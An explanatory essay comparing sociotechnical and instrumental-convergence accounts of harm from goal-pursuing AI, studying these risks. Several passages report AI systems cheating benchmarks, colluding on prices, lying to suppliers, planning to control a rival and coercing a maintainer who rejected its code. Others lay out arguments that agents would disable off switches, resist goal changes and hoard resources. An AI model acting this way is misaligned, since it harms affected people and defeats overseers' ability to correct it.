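# Sociotechnical and instrumental-convergence explanations of harm from goal-pursuing AI

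## Two explanations of harm from systems that keep pursuing a goal

Some AI systems work toward a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers have two main explanations of why such systems can be dangerous. The *sociotechnical account* attributes the harm to a poor fit between the system's objective and the people, institutions and other systems around it. An objective that covers only part of what matters can do damage in a complicated society, even if the system does exactly what its owner asked. The *instrumental-convergence argument* attributes the harm to the means of achieving goals. Survival, resources and control help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to seek them, which may bring the agents into conflict with people. Separate research communities developed the two explanations, and they disagree about which dangers deserve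 attention first.

### A system that keeps going

Claude Code, a programming assistant made by Anthropic, is one example. It connects a language model (a program trained to produce text) to tools that let the model read files, edit them and run commands. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, when a user types "fix the failing tests", the model might run the tests, read the errors, find the code responsible, edit it and run the tests again. The user sets the goal, and the model chooses each step based on what it learned from the previous one, sometimes taking dozens of steps in a row.

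An agent normally stops when its model judges the work done. The /goal command gives that judgement to a second model. The user types a condition, and after each turn the second model decides whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. If it is not yet met, the agent keeps working. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a user who asks for a homepage Lighthouse score of 90 or above and tells the agent to stop after five tries.

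Persistent pursuit of a goal can mean only that a system has an objective, chooses its own steps, takes many of them, and tries another when one fails. The system need not want anything. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no widely accepted definition of an AI agent. It sorts systems by four characteristics taken from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which treats agency as a matter of degree and considers only how far a system acts as if someone had built it to achieve an objective.

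### Objectives, proxies and two ways of going wrong

An *objective* is what a system is set or trained to achieve, such as an accessibility score of 90 from Lighthouse, a tool in Google's Chrome browser that grades web pages out of 100. This score is a *proxy measure*, an easily checked stand-in for something harder to check, in this case whether people with disabilities can use the page.

In the Conffab talk *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, the web developer Manuel Matuzović describes testing how far a proxy, the Lighthouse accessibility score, could diverge from actual accessibility. He started with a plain, usable page and made it worse line by line, hiding the content from screen readers (programs that read pages aloud to blind people), cancelling every key press, disabling mouse clicks and fading the text to 3 percent opacity. The score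 dropped twice, to 95 and to 94, and each time he found another way to do the same damage without the tool detecting it. The finished page had a perfect score, but practically no one could use it.

Matuzović did this as a joke. An AI system is *reward hacking* when it earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The reward is the number that grades its behaviour. Chan and colleagues give the example of a system trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It left the course and kept turning in circles, collecting points without finishing the race.

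Agents built on language models do this in more ordinary work. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven such agents three kinds of data-modelling task, each with a planted shortcut. In one, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of an answer it was supposed to predict. A hidden test with new users exposed this shortcut. Across the three tasks, the agents cheated in 57.1 percent of runs according to two language-model judges, and in 59.5 percent according to a third judge from an unrelated model family. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent.

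*Goal misgeneralization* is a different failure, and a better score does not by itself prevent it. The training objective is right, but the system learns a different goal that earns the same reward in training, and it keeps pursuing that goal competently when circumstances change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. In the default version, the coin is always at the far right end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and moved the coin to the middle. The agent ran to the end of the level and typically ignored the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had always earned the same reward in training, so training could not favour one goal over the other.

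*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that if the training situations fit two goals that diverge elsewhere, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one when they diverge. More varied training can help a good deal. In the CoinRun experiment, an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere.

### Whose goal, how far ahead, and at what odds

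The *principal* is the person or organization a system acts for, which in the Lighthouse example is the owner of the homepage. The term comes from economics, where principal-agent theory studies what happens when one party delegates work to another that has different information and incentives. A *third party* is someone the system affects who is neither its principal nor its developer, such as a blind visitor to the homepage.

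A system's *horizon* is how far into the future the consequences it considers or is trained on extend. A video recommender trained to get the next click has a short horizon, while one trained on how much a person will watch over the next year has a long one and could gain by changing what that person likes. Long sequences of actions also give errors time to spread. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failures in agents built on language models, points out that even a small gap between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone notices.

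*Expected utility* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an agent values a web page at its Lighthouse score. A cautious edit is certain to bring the score to 85. A complete rewrite has an 80 percent chance of scoring 100 and a 20 percent chance of breaking the page, which then scores 0. The rewrite's expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, so the agent should choose the cautious edit. But the user in Anthropic's example asked for a score of 90 or above. If the agent values meeting that target at 1 and missing it at 0, the cautious edit has an expected utility of 0 and the rewrite has 0.8, so the agent should choose the rewrite despite the risk of breaking the page.

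An *expected-utility maximizer* scores every possible outcome of each option on one fixed scale, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and always picks the option with the highest sum. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines a rational agent in much the same way. Real systems may be considerably less coherent.

### The two explanations

The sociotechnical account starts with what the objective leaves out. Designers have to give the system something measurable to pursue, and this usually covers only part of what the people affected care about. Once the system is in use, people adapt to it, organizations come to rely on it and other systems react to it. Its effects on the unmeasured things build up, even if no single decision looks serious. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher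 rents across the United States. On this account, the harm depends on where people deploy the system, how many people it affects and who has the standing to object. It can occur even if the system is not very capable, does not resist anyone and has no preference about being switched off.

An *instrumental goal* is one worth having for the sake of another goal, and it is *convergent* if it helps with most final goals. Getting money is an example, and so is staying in operation, since an agent that someone has switched off can do nothing more for its goal. Many of these goals are ways to gain or keep *power*, the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. According to the instrumental-convergence argument, an agent capable enough to see this has reason to pursue them whatever its final goal, and people who own the resources or can switch it off may be in its way. Marvin Minsky, one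 of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. On this account, the content of the goal matters much less than the agent's ability to plan and act on it.

### Narrow is not the same as bounded

People in this debate sometimes use "bounded" or "limited" for two different kinds of objective. A *narrow objective* measures only part of what the people affected care about. An objective with *bounded utility* has a highest possible score, so an agent can in principle achieve it completely.

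An objective can be both narrow and unbounded. In the best-known thought experiment about instrumental convergence, a machine's objective is to make as many paperclips as possible. This objective is narrow because only paperclips count, and unbounded because one more paperclip is always better.

A goal can also be bounded without being narrow. Suppose a town asks a system to plan a street fair, and the plan succeeds completely when everyone the fair affects, from the stallholders to the ambulance drivers who need the road, would accept it without reservation if they knew all the facts. This goal is broad because it is defined to include everything those people care about, and it is bounded because there is nothing further to gain once they would all accept the plan. Nobody knows how to express such a goal as a number, but the example only has to show that a goal can coherently be both broad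 and bounded.

The perfect Lighthouse score is both a narrow goal and a bounded one, which makes the two properties easy to confuse. Its ceiling of 100 did not protect visitors to Matuzović's page, because he reached that ceiling at their expense. A paperclip machine's objective might include human welfare and still have no upper limit. Minsky's machine has a bounded goal, since it either has a proof or does not, yet Minsky meant it as a warning about an agent that takes over everything. Whether a ceiling on the goal would restrain such an agent is one of the main points in dispute.

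A goal is bounded in the sense used here only if the agent can finish it. Mathematicians also call a quantity bounded if it has a ceiling it never reaches. For example, an agent that values *n* paperclips at 1 − 1/*n* can never reach a value of 1, and each further paperclip still adds a little, so the agent can never finish. A limit on effort, such as "stop after five tries", does not make a goal bounded either, because it ends the pursuit from outside and leaves the goal unchanged.

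Anthropic tells users of the /goal command that a good condition usually includes the constraints that matter, such as that no other test file changes. Listing constraints helps when a goal is too narrow, but it covers only what the user can think to list.

### Two research communities

The sociotechnical account comes mostly from research on algorithms already in use, in areas such as health care, finance and policing. People who do this research often call their field FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, and its two main conferences date from 2018. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces FATE to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. It traces the other community, AI safety, to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became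 far more capable than people. Steve Omohundro's 2008 essay on the "basic AI drives" was an early statement of the instrumental-convergence argument. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then turned these concerns into a technical research agenda.

The research communities correspond only loosely to the two explanations. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 agenda, included reward hacking and negative side effects among its five problems, and side effects are the sort of thing a narrow objective leaves out. Many FATE researchers would say that the trouble starts before anyone writes an objective, with the question of whose interests it will represent.

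The communities have quarrelled most over priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public attention. Roytburg and Miller report that critics of AI safety argue that speculation about future catastrophe draws talent and money away from work on harms that are happening now, often to people who are already badly off. They also report the complaint that calls for justice or inclusion in AI ethics can be too vague for an engineer to act on.

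Researchers in the two camps mostly write with others in their own camp. In 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that about 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between camps. However, they sorted the papers partly by keyword, and 51 percent of authors with two or more papers fell into a mixed category under the same keywords. The camps therefore seem to share vocabulary more than they share coauthors.

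Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify 3,536 AI ethics and AI safety papers by how they treat the other field, and it labeled 95.4 percent "disengaged". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper on bias in lending that never mentions AI safety may just have had no reason to. Among the remaining 163 papers, ethics papers were more likely to attack the other field outright, while safety papers were more likely to present the two fields' concerns side by side or try to combine them.

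Some researchers have tried to bring the two fields together. Chan and colleagues published their paper at a FATE conference and presented it as a continuation of FATE work, yet it covers reward hacking and convergent instrumental goals alongside rents and recommender systems. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both concerns in its name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting from shared problems and leave open whether the communities or their worldviews can, or should, come together. In their sample, the fields engaged each other most directly over how to give a system the right values. Papers that tried to bridge the divide and papers that attacked the other side both took up that subject about three times as often as disengaged papers did. Some of the attacking papers doubted that plural and contested values can go into a single target at all.

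## How narrow objectives cause harm in complex social settings

Companies rarely try to build contested values into the AI systems they run, and instead have them pursue revenue or time spent watching. Chan and colleagues develop the sociotechnical account of the harm this can cause, and ask how that harm changes as developers give systems more freedom to act.

### What makes a system more agentic

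Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. *Underspecification* is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without being told how. *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. *Long-term planning* is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or how far ahead it predicts.

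Chan and colleagues use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses which papers to read, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. The user no longer has to say which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to. A factory robot can run for months without an operator, but it affects only the product in front of it, so Chan and colleagues call it autonomous but not agentic.

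A theory of harm can treat agency as a matter of degree, without a threshold at which a program becomes an agent, because each characteristic of agency removes a chance for someone to notice a problem. If people don't specify how a system should reach its goal, they don't review its method. If the system acts directly, no clerk can catch a bad decision before it affects someone. If it plans over a long period, a single decision may reveal little about the overall plan.

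Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people behind the machine, including the low-paid workers who label its data. Chan and colleagues share this worry but defend the term, arguing that people who think an AI system cannot possibly have agency will fail to notice when they are handing over their own. They use the term partly to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They still hold people responsible for harm, just as a court can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring even though the employee who caused the harm can make decisions. They also want attention to the economic incentives and company cultures that push developers to release systems early.

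The comparison with employers works best when one employee has done one identifiable wrong, which is not the case for many of the harms in the sociotechnical account.

### From an omission to a harm

Suppose two landlords in a small town own 100 flats each. At $1,000 a month they fill every flat, so each earns $100,000. If both charge $1,100, each fills 95 flats and earns $104,500. If only one of them charges $1,100, that landlord fills 85 flats and earns $93,500, while the other still fills all 100 and earns $100,000.

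A landlord acting alone has no reason to raise the rent. If it buys pricing software that experiments only with its own rents, the software will try $1,100, lose the landlord $6,500 a month, and go back to $1,000. If both landlords subscribe to the same software, and it can move both rents together, it will find the extra $4,500 a month for each of them. The program may be identical in both cases, with only its position in the market changed.

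The software counts only the rent collected, not what tenants can afford. At the higher price, 190 households each pay $100 more a month, or $19,000 in total, and ten flats stand empty. The landlords lose $10,000 a month in rent on the empty flats, so they gain only $9,000. The software counts this as an improvement, even though the tenants lose more than the landlords gain.

The software can exploit tenants even if nobody designed it to. A program that searches for higher revenue does nothing to protect what its objective leaves out, and if it can raise revenue at the expense of something unmeasured, a thorough search will tend to find a way. Manuel Matuzović had to look deliberately for ways to ruin his web page without lowering its Lighthouse score, whereas an optimizer does this kind of search as part of its normal operation.

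People and rival systems then adapt. If $1,000 and $1,100 are the only possible rents, the higher rent holds without any threat or promise, because a landlord that returned to $1,000 would see its income fall from $104,500 to $100,000. If rents in between are possible, a landlord may gain by undercutting its rival, since it would earn $105,000 if it could fill all its flats at $1,050. The higher rent then lasts only if something discourages cuts, such as a rule in the software or the expectation that the rival will cut too. Meanwhile, some tenants may move further from work, and a third landlord who arrives later may take $1,100 to be the going rate. By then it is hard to tell what the rent would otherwise have been.

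Chan and colleagues call a harm *systemic* if it is pervasively embedded in society and *delayed* if its cause takes time to have an effect. Low-stakes decisions can produce both kinds, and the combined harm can be hard to repair. An extra $100 in rent on one flat would not interest a regulator, but the same increase across this small town costs tenants $228,000 over a year.

There may also be nobody who can see the total effect or answer for it. Tenants see only their own rent, and landlords see only their own accounts. The software company can see everything, but its customers are the landlords. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that US law has tried for well over a century to keep prices fair by banning backroom deals, but this example involved no such deal. Chan and colleagues add that designers may knowingly release a faulty system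 if the harm will fall on other people.

The pricing software serves both its principals well throughout. It does not seek power and would not resist being switched off. The sociotechnical account is strongest here, because making the software more obedient to the landlords would not help the tenants.

### The rent-setting cases

The example simplifies a real dispute. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that the software relied on nonpublic, competitively sensitive information that landlords shared, and that it included features designed to limit rent decreases and otherwise align prices among competitors. In the two-landlord example, a limit on rent decreases would keep a landlord from trying $1,050.

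Renters also filed a series of class actions in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements, according to a filing of October 15, 2026. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025.

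The federal government has also been settling its case. Under terms proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' nonpublic data when its software generates rents, and could train its models on nonpublic data only if the data was at least 12 months old. It would also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts. *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026) reports that a judge approved a separate settlement with the landlord Greystar in March 2026. In July 2026, the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for another landlord, Willow Bridge, still referred to the entry of RealPage's own judgment as a future event. The District of Columbia is also suing RealPage and several landlords, and the judge has cancelled the trial date of March 29, 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

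None of these settlements establishes that the software raised rents. RealPage denies any wrongdoing. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the landlords who settled with the renters also deny wrongdoing, and it describes the agreements as a way to avoid the risk and cost of further litigation. Companies sometimes pay to end lawsuits they might have won, so the size of the fund is a poor guide to the size of the harm. Chan and colleagues hedged their 2023 remark about rents, and the courts have not resolved the question since.

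The RealPage case could also be described as an ordinary cartel that used software. According to the Justice Department, RealPage hosted meetings at which competing property managers shared sensitive information, and people fixed prices at meetings long before pricing algorithms existed. This is consistent with the sociotechnical account, which doesn't claim that the software acted alone. But if people arranged the coordination, the case is weak evidence of what would happen if they handed the decisions to more capable systems and didn't coordinate with each other.

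The dispute over the settlement is about the same issue. Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, who called the settlement a sham because fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. The two-landlord example partly supports him, since the software there needs no secret information about either landlord. It only has to change both rents and measure the effect on revenue. But the proposed terms also address the features that aligned prices, which are more directly involved in the mechanism than the data are.

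### Reaching high prices without an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether algorithms can arrive at high prices without any human arrangement. They simulated a market in which a separate learning program set each firm's prices. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate, and each was rewarded only for its own firm's profit. They regularly settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. The programs had learned to punish undercutting without being told to. This took a very large number of simulated rounds, so the result is less alarming for a shop that changes its prices once a day.

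In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested pricing agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the strongest language models. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed the prices.

Evidence from real markets is harder to get because companies seldom announce which software sets their prices. In a study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues used sudden changes in pricing behaviour to infer which stations had adopted an algorithm. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted one. This matches the landlord example, where the software finds the higher price only when it covers both landlords. The petrol study is the best support here for the idea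 that the harm depends on the market around the algorithm, but the researchers had to guess which stations were using one.

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has found language models that propose cartels outright. In its Vending-Bench test, a model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena games among Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In those games, only Fable 5 initiated price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

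In one run, Fable 5's written reasoning ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, even in a simulation, so the model had the relevant knowledge. Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement with a competitor that could pass as "market stabilization". A bank balance is a narrow objective that omits customers and competition law, so the sociotechnical account would predict pressure toward such agreements.

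Still, the objective cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 had the same objective in the same market and refused every offer, and Fable 5 itself would not commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. A model's trained dispositions evidently matter alongside what it is told to maximize. The collusion also did not win Fable 5 the game, since it finished behind both rivals. Fable 5 often referred to the customers in its reasoning as part of a simulation, so it might behave differently with real ones.

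Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. GPT-6 Sol stayed out of cartels and won three of its four Arena games, but it kept goods it had never paid for. This is roughly what one would expect if training had removed one way of making money at other people's expense without changing the objective. With so few games, the results could also just reflect differences between the models.

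One detail from the Fable 5 runs fits the instrumental-convergence explanation better. The model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs describes this as power-seeking. The plan served the same narrow objective as the cartels, but it did so by seeking control over another business, which would be useful for many other goals.

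### Recommender systems and what people want

The software in the rent example treats tenants' preferences as fixed and sets rents accordingly. A recommender system that optimizes over a long horizon can also gain by changing its users' preferences.

Suppose a video service recommends ten videos a month to a user and can choose between woodworking and political outrage. If shown woodworking videos, the user clicks on three every month. If shown outrage videos, the user clicks on only two in the first month, but develops a taste for them and clicks on six a month after that. A system trained to maximize clicks in the first month recommends woodworking, which gets three clicks rather than two. A system trained to maximize clicks over a year recommends outrage, which gets 2 + 11 × 6 = 68 clicks rather than 3 × 12 = 36. The longer horizon rewards the system for changing what the user likes.

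The numbers in the example are invented, but the incentive is general. Chan and colleagues cite three papers showing that recommenders with long horizons have an incentive to change or manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and psychology if this raises the measure they are optimizing. Planning is not strictly necessary. One of the papers showed that under some training procedures, even a simple predictive algorithm can shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them, because people whose tastes have narrowed are easier to predict.

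Here the harm to the user is a means to the goal, which brings the sociotechnical account close to the instrumental-convergence argument, but the two differ. Changing what people like to watch helps a system scored on what they watch, but it would do little for a system that designs bridges. The recommender in the example also has no incentive to stay in operation unless its training somehow rewards that as well.

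A recommender with an incentive to change users' preferences won't necessarily learn to do so. The strategy has to come up during training, and its effect on users has to be strong enough to detect among everything else that affects their clicks. The concern is still practical, because by 2023 YouTube, Meta and Spotify had all put recommenders based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) into live products. But Chan and colleagues describe measuring such preference changes in real systems as an open problem. They also report evidence both for and against the broader claim that social media contributes to mental illness and polarization.

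Experiments with real users suggest that changing how a feed is ranked can shift political attitudes at least slightly, though not always detectably. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. After three months, the users were spending much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant change in political polarization. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) instead reordered people's feeds on X to show more or less partisan hostility, and feelings toward the opposing party moved by about two points on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment made the comparison the argument needs, between a recommender trained on a long horizon and one trained on a short horizon.

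### Does the account explain harm only after the fact?

Because any objective leaves out nearly everything, a critic can claim to have explained any harm after it happens by pointing out that the objective did not mention it. If the sociotechnical account did no more than this, it could never be wrong, and it would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to release a system.

Chan and colleagues would reject the charge, since they wrote the paper to help people anticipate harm. They propose small experiments and simulations before a system is widely used. They treat a potential harm in a simulation as a reason to investigate further, but warn that finding none does not mean the system is safe. The warning is sensible because a small simulation will miss much of what happens in a real society, but it also makes a forecast of harm difficult to refute.

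The account does make predictions that could prove wrong, once someone fills in the details. In the landlord example, it predicts that prices will rise where competing sellers use algorithms and stay the same where only one seller does. The German petrol study could have contradicted this but did not. The recommender argument predicts that longer training horizons will change users' preferences more, other things being equal. Platforms could test this, but outsiders mostly cannot. The account predicts well when it includes a definite model of how people will respond, but rather badly when it is only a general warning about complexity.

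The claim that more agentic systems cause more harm has weaker support. Rent-setting software, the account's main example, scores low on several of the four characteristics. It recommends prices that a property manager can reject, and nothing in the allegations depends on long-term planning. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the suspected harms of social media likewise involve no algorithm trained to act over long periods. These cases are good evidence that simple systems can do widespread damage, but showing that the damage grows with agency would require comparing more and less agentic systems doing the same job. Chan and colleagues call for ways to measure agency so that researchers can make such comparisons.

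Other critics complain that such forecasts are *techno-deterministic*, meaning that they present the arrival of more agentic systems as inevitable and so understate developers' responsibility. Chan and colleagues expect companies and armies to want these systems for profit and military advantage. But they reply that a person can campaign to ban a use of AI and still study how to limit the harm if the campaign fails. They admit that such study may make the technology look more inevitable and suggest framing it carefully, which seems a limited response to a real problem.

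### Agents that act against correction

The most serious difficulty for the sociotechnical account arises after someone notices the harm. In the landlord example, the remedy is simple in principle. A regulator sees the total and orders a change to the objective, and the software pursues the new objective as readily as the old one. In the sociotechnical account, the obstacles to this remedy are people's lack of information, authority or incentive to act. The account is much less useful if the system itself is an obstacle.

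Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which an agent acted against the person correcting it. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to coerce him into reversing the decision. By the standards of the sociotechnical account, the situation should have been good, because a responsible person was in a position to review the code and rejected it.

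A defender of the account can answer that the setting still contributed much to the harm. Somebody had let the agent publish without supervision, and volunteers who maintain free software have little protection against such campaigns. Both points are fair and suggest useful precautions, but they do not explain why the agent targeted this person in particular. It targeted him because he stood between it and its goal, an explanation that comes from the theory of means and ends. This is a single incident, however, and the agent was fighting over a rejected contribution, which is very different from resisting shutdown.

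Besides the loss of collective control over important decisions, Chan and colleagues list convergent instrumental goals as a further, uncertain source of harm. They highlight the possibility that a system could gain power over others through manipulation or threats without being told to. Their evidence is a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which found that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth and persuading its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues caution that expressing a desire to pursue a goal is different from pursuing it, and they take the result only as an additional reason for care.

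The account therefore allows for strategic agents but gives no reason to expect them. Rents, clicks and vending-machine profits are unrelated objectives, and each leaves out different things. The way these omissions cause social harm does not imply that systems pursuing such objectives would all come to seek money, influence or their own continued operation.

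## Why agents with different goals would seek the same means

One of the earliest statements of the instrumental-convergence argument concerned a machine with an apparently harmless goal. At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, Ron Arkin ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Steve Omohundro responded in his own talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that a chess robot could do harm too. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

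The robot need not value any of these things for its own sake, because each increases the number of chess games it can expect to play and win. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print 2008), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with most other things they want.

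Bostrom divides the argument into two theses. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so even a very intelligent machine might want to calculate the digits of pi for ever. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, some means make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If both are true, people could predict some of an agent's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its goal. Bostrom expects such predictions to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

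### Staying in operation

In Scientific American, Stuart Russell illustrates the argument with a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch anything if it is dead. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, uses the same point to answer the claim that a machine won't resist shutdown unless someone programs it to value survival. Even a robot that is otherwise indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would prevent it from achieving its goal.

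Suppose the robot is certain to deliver the coffee unless someone switches it off, and there is a 4 percent chance that someone will. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 96 percent of the time. If it can disable the switch without anyone noticing, it always succeeds. But if there is a 10 percent chance that people will catch it tampering and stop it, disabling the switch lowers its chance of success to 90 percent, and it does better to leave the switch alone. The robot has a reason to stay in operation in both cases, but whether it disables the switch depends on how likely people are to catch and stop it.

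Bostrom adds that an agent has reason to protect itself only if its goal extends some way into the future and its presence makes success more likely. If a second robot would fetch the coffee equally well, the first has little such reason. Software can also copy itself, so any one copy may matter little to the goal as long as something keeps pursuing it.

Russell's argument depends on the robot being sure of its objective. His slides, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, include a theorem that a robot uncertain about its objective has a positive incentive to let a person switch it off. If the person chooses to switch it off, that is evidence that the robot was about to do something the person didn't want.

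### Keeping the same goal

An agent judges its plans by its current goal, including any plan to change that goal. If the owner of the chess robot wants to reprogram it to care only about checkers, the robot can predict that it will stop playing chess, which by its current goal is almost as bad as being destroyed. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Before the change, the agent would have had good reason to stop the arsonist, and it would have had the same reason to stop a well-meaning engineer from changing its goal.

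A regulator can have the objective of the landlords' pricing software changed because the software does nothing to protect it. A capable planner with a settled goal could be harder to correct, because it would have a reason to prevent the change or to hide the behaviour that made people want it.

An agent might change its goal when doing so serves the original goal. For example, it might delete a part it never expects to use if storing that part takes a lot of resources, or give itself a lasting preference for retaliation so that rivals believe its threats. Bostrom also describes agents whose final goals concern their own goals, such as an agent that wants to become compassionate, and he points out that people often let their values drift. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't yet care about children. Goal preservation therefore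 seems to be a strong tendency in an agent with one fixed goal, but a much weaker one in an agent whose goals are as unsettled as a person's.

### Becoming more capable

A better algorithm or a faster way of learning helps an agent with everything it does afterwards, so an improvement can be worthwhile even if it takes a lot of resources. Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement by denying a system access to its own code, because if a change would serve the system's goal, getting around the barrier becomes another problem to solve. Even a system with a built-in aversion to changing itself might build a second program to do the improved computation. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes the process as self-reinforcing, because systems that acquire more resources can use them to become more rational.

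Bostrom is more guarded about whether every agent would seek greater intelligence. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and thinking takes time and hardware. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain once it has attached itself permanently to a rock. Bostrom also doubts Omohundro's claim that the threat of exploitation by shrewd rivals gives every agent a strong reason to remove its inconsistencies, since an agent that never meets such rivals loses little by keeping them.

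He treats better technology as a separate convergent goal, with a similar qualification. An agent has reason to want technology that serves its own goals without unacceptable drawbacks, but not necessarily to want all technology to advance. Handloom weavers, for example, may have had good reason to oppose mechanized looms, which were more efficient but made the weavers' skills worthless.

### Acquiring resources

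The last drive Omohundro describes is to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. An agent whose goal doesn't involve people has no initial reason to care whom it hurts in acquiring them. Different goals can then lead to conflict because people already use land, electricity and computers, and an agent that values these only as means may still compete with people for them.

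Bostrom thinks it is unwarranted to assume that a very advanced agent with no rivals to impress would stop acquiring resources once it had enough to run itself, even if people accumulate wealth mainly for comfort and status. With mature technology, the agent could turn almost any matter into faster computers, backup copies or defences. Expanding would also take less effort, since an agent that could build a self-reproducing space probe would only have to launch one. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use material from elsewhere to protect the planet and calculate better ways of running it.

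Bostrom limits this conclusion too. Getting more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent without easy ways to gather and use them, and equally powerful competitors may have already taken everything within reach. His most dramatic prediction, a sphere of infrastructure expanding through space, concerns a *singleton*, a superintelligent agent with no serious opposition. Resources can be useful to other agents too, but that doesn't imply that those agents should try to get as many as possible.

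### Exactly one million paperclips

Limiting how much an agent has to produce does not necessarily limit the resources it will use. Bostrom's 2012 paper gives the example of an agent that has to make only 32 paperclips, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses one million instead.

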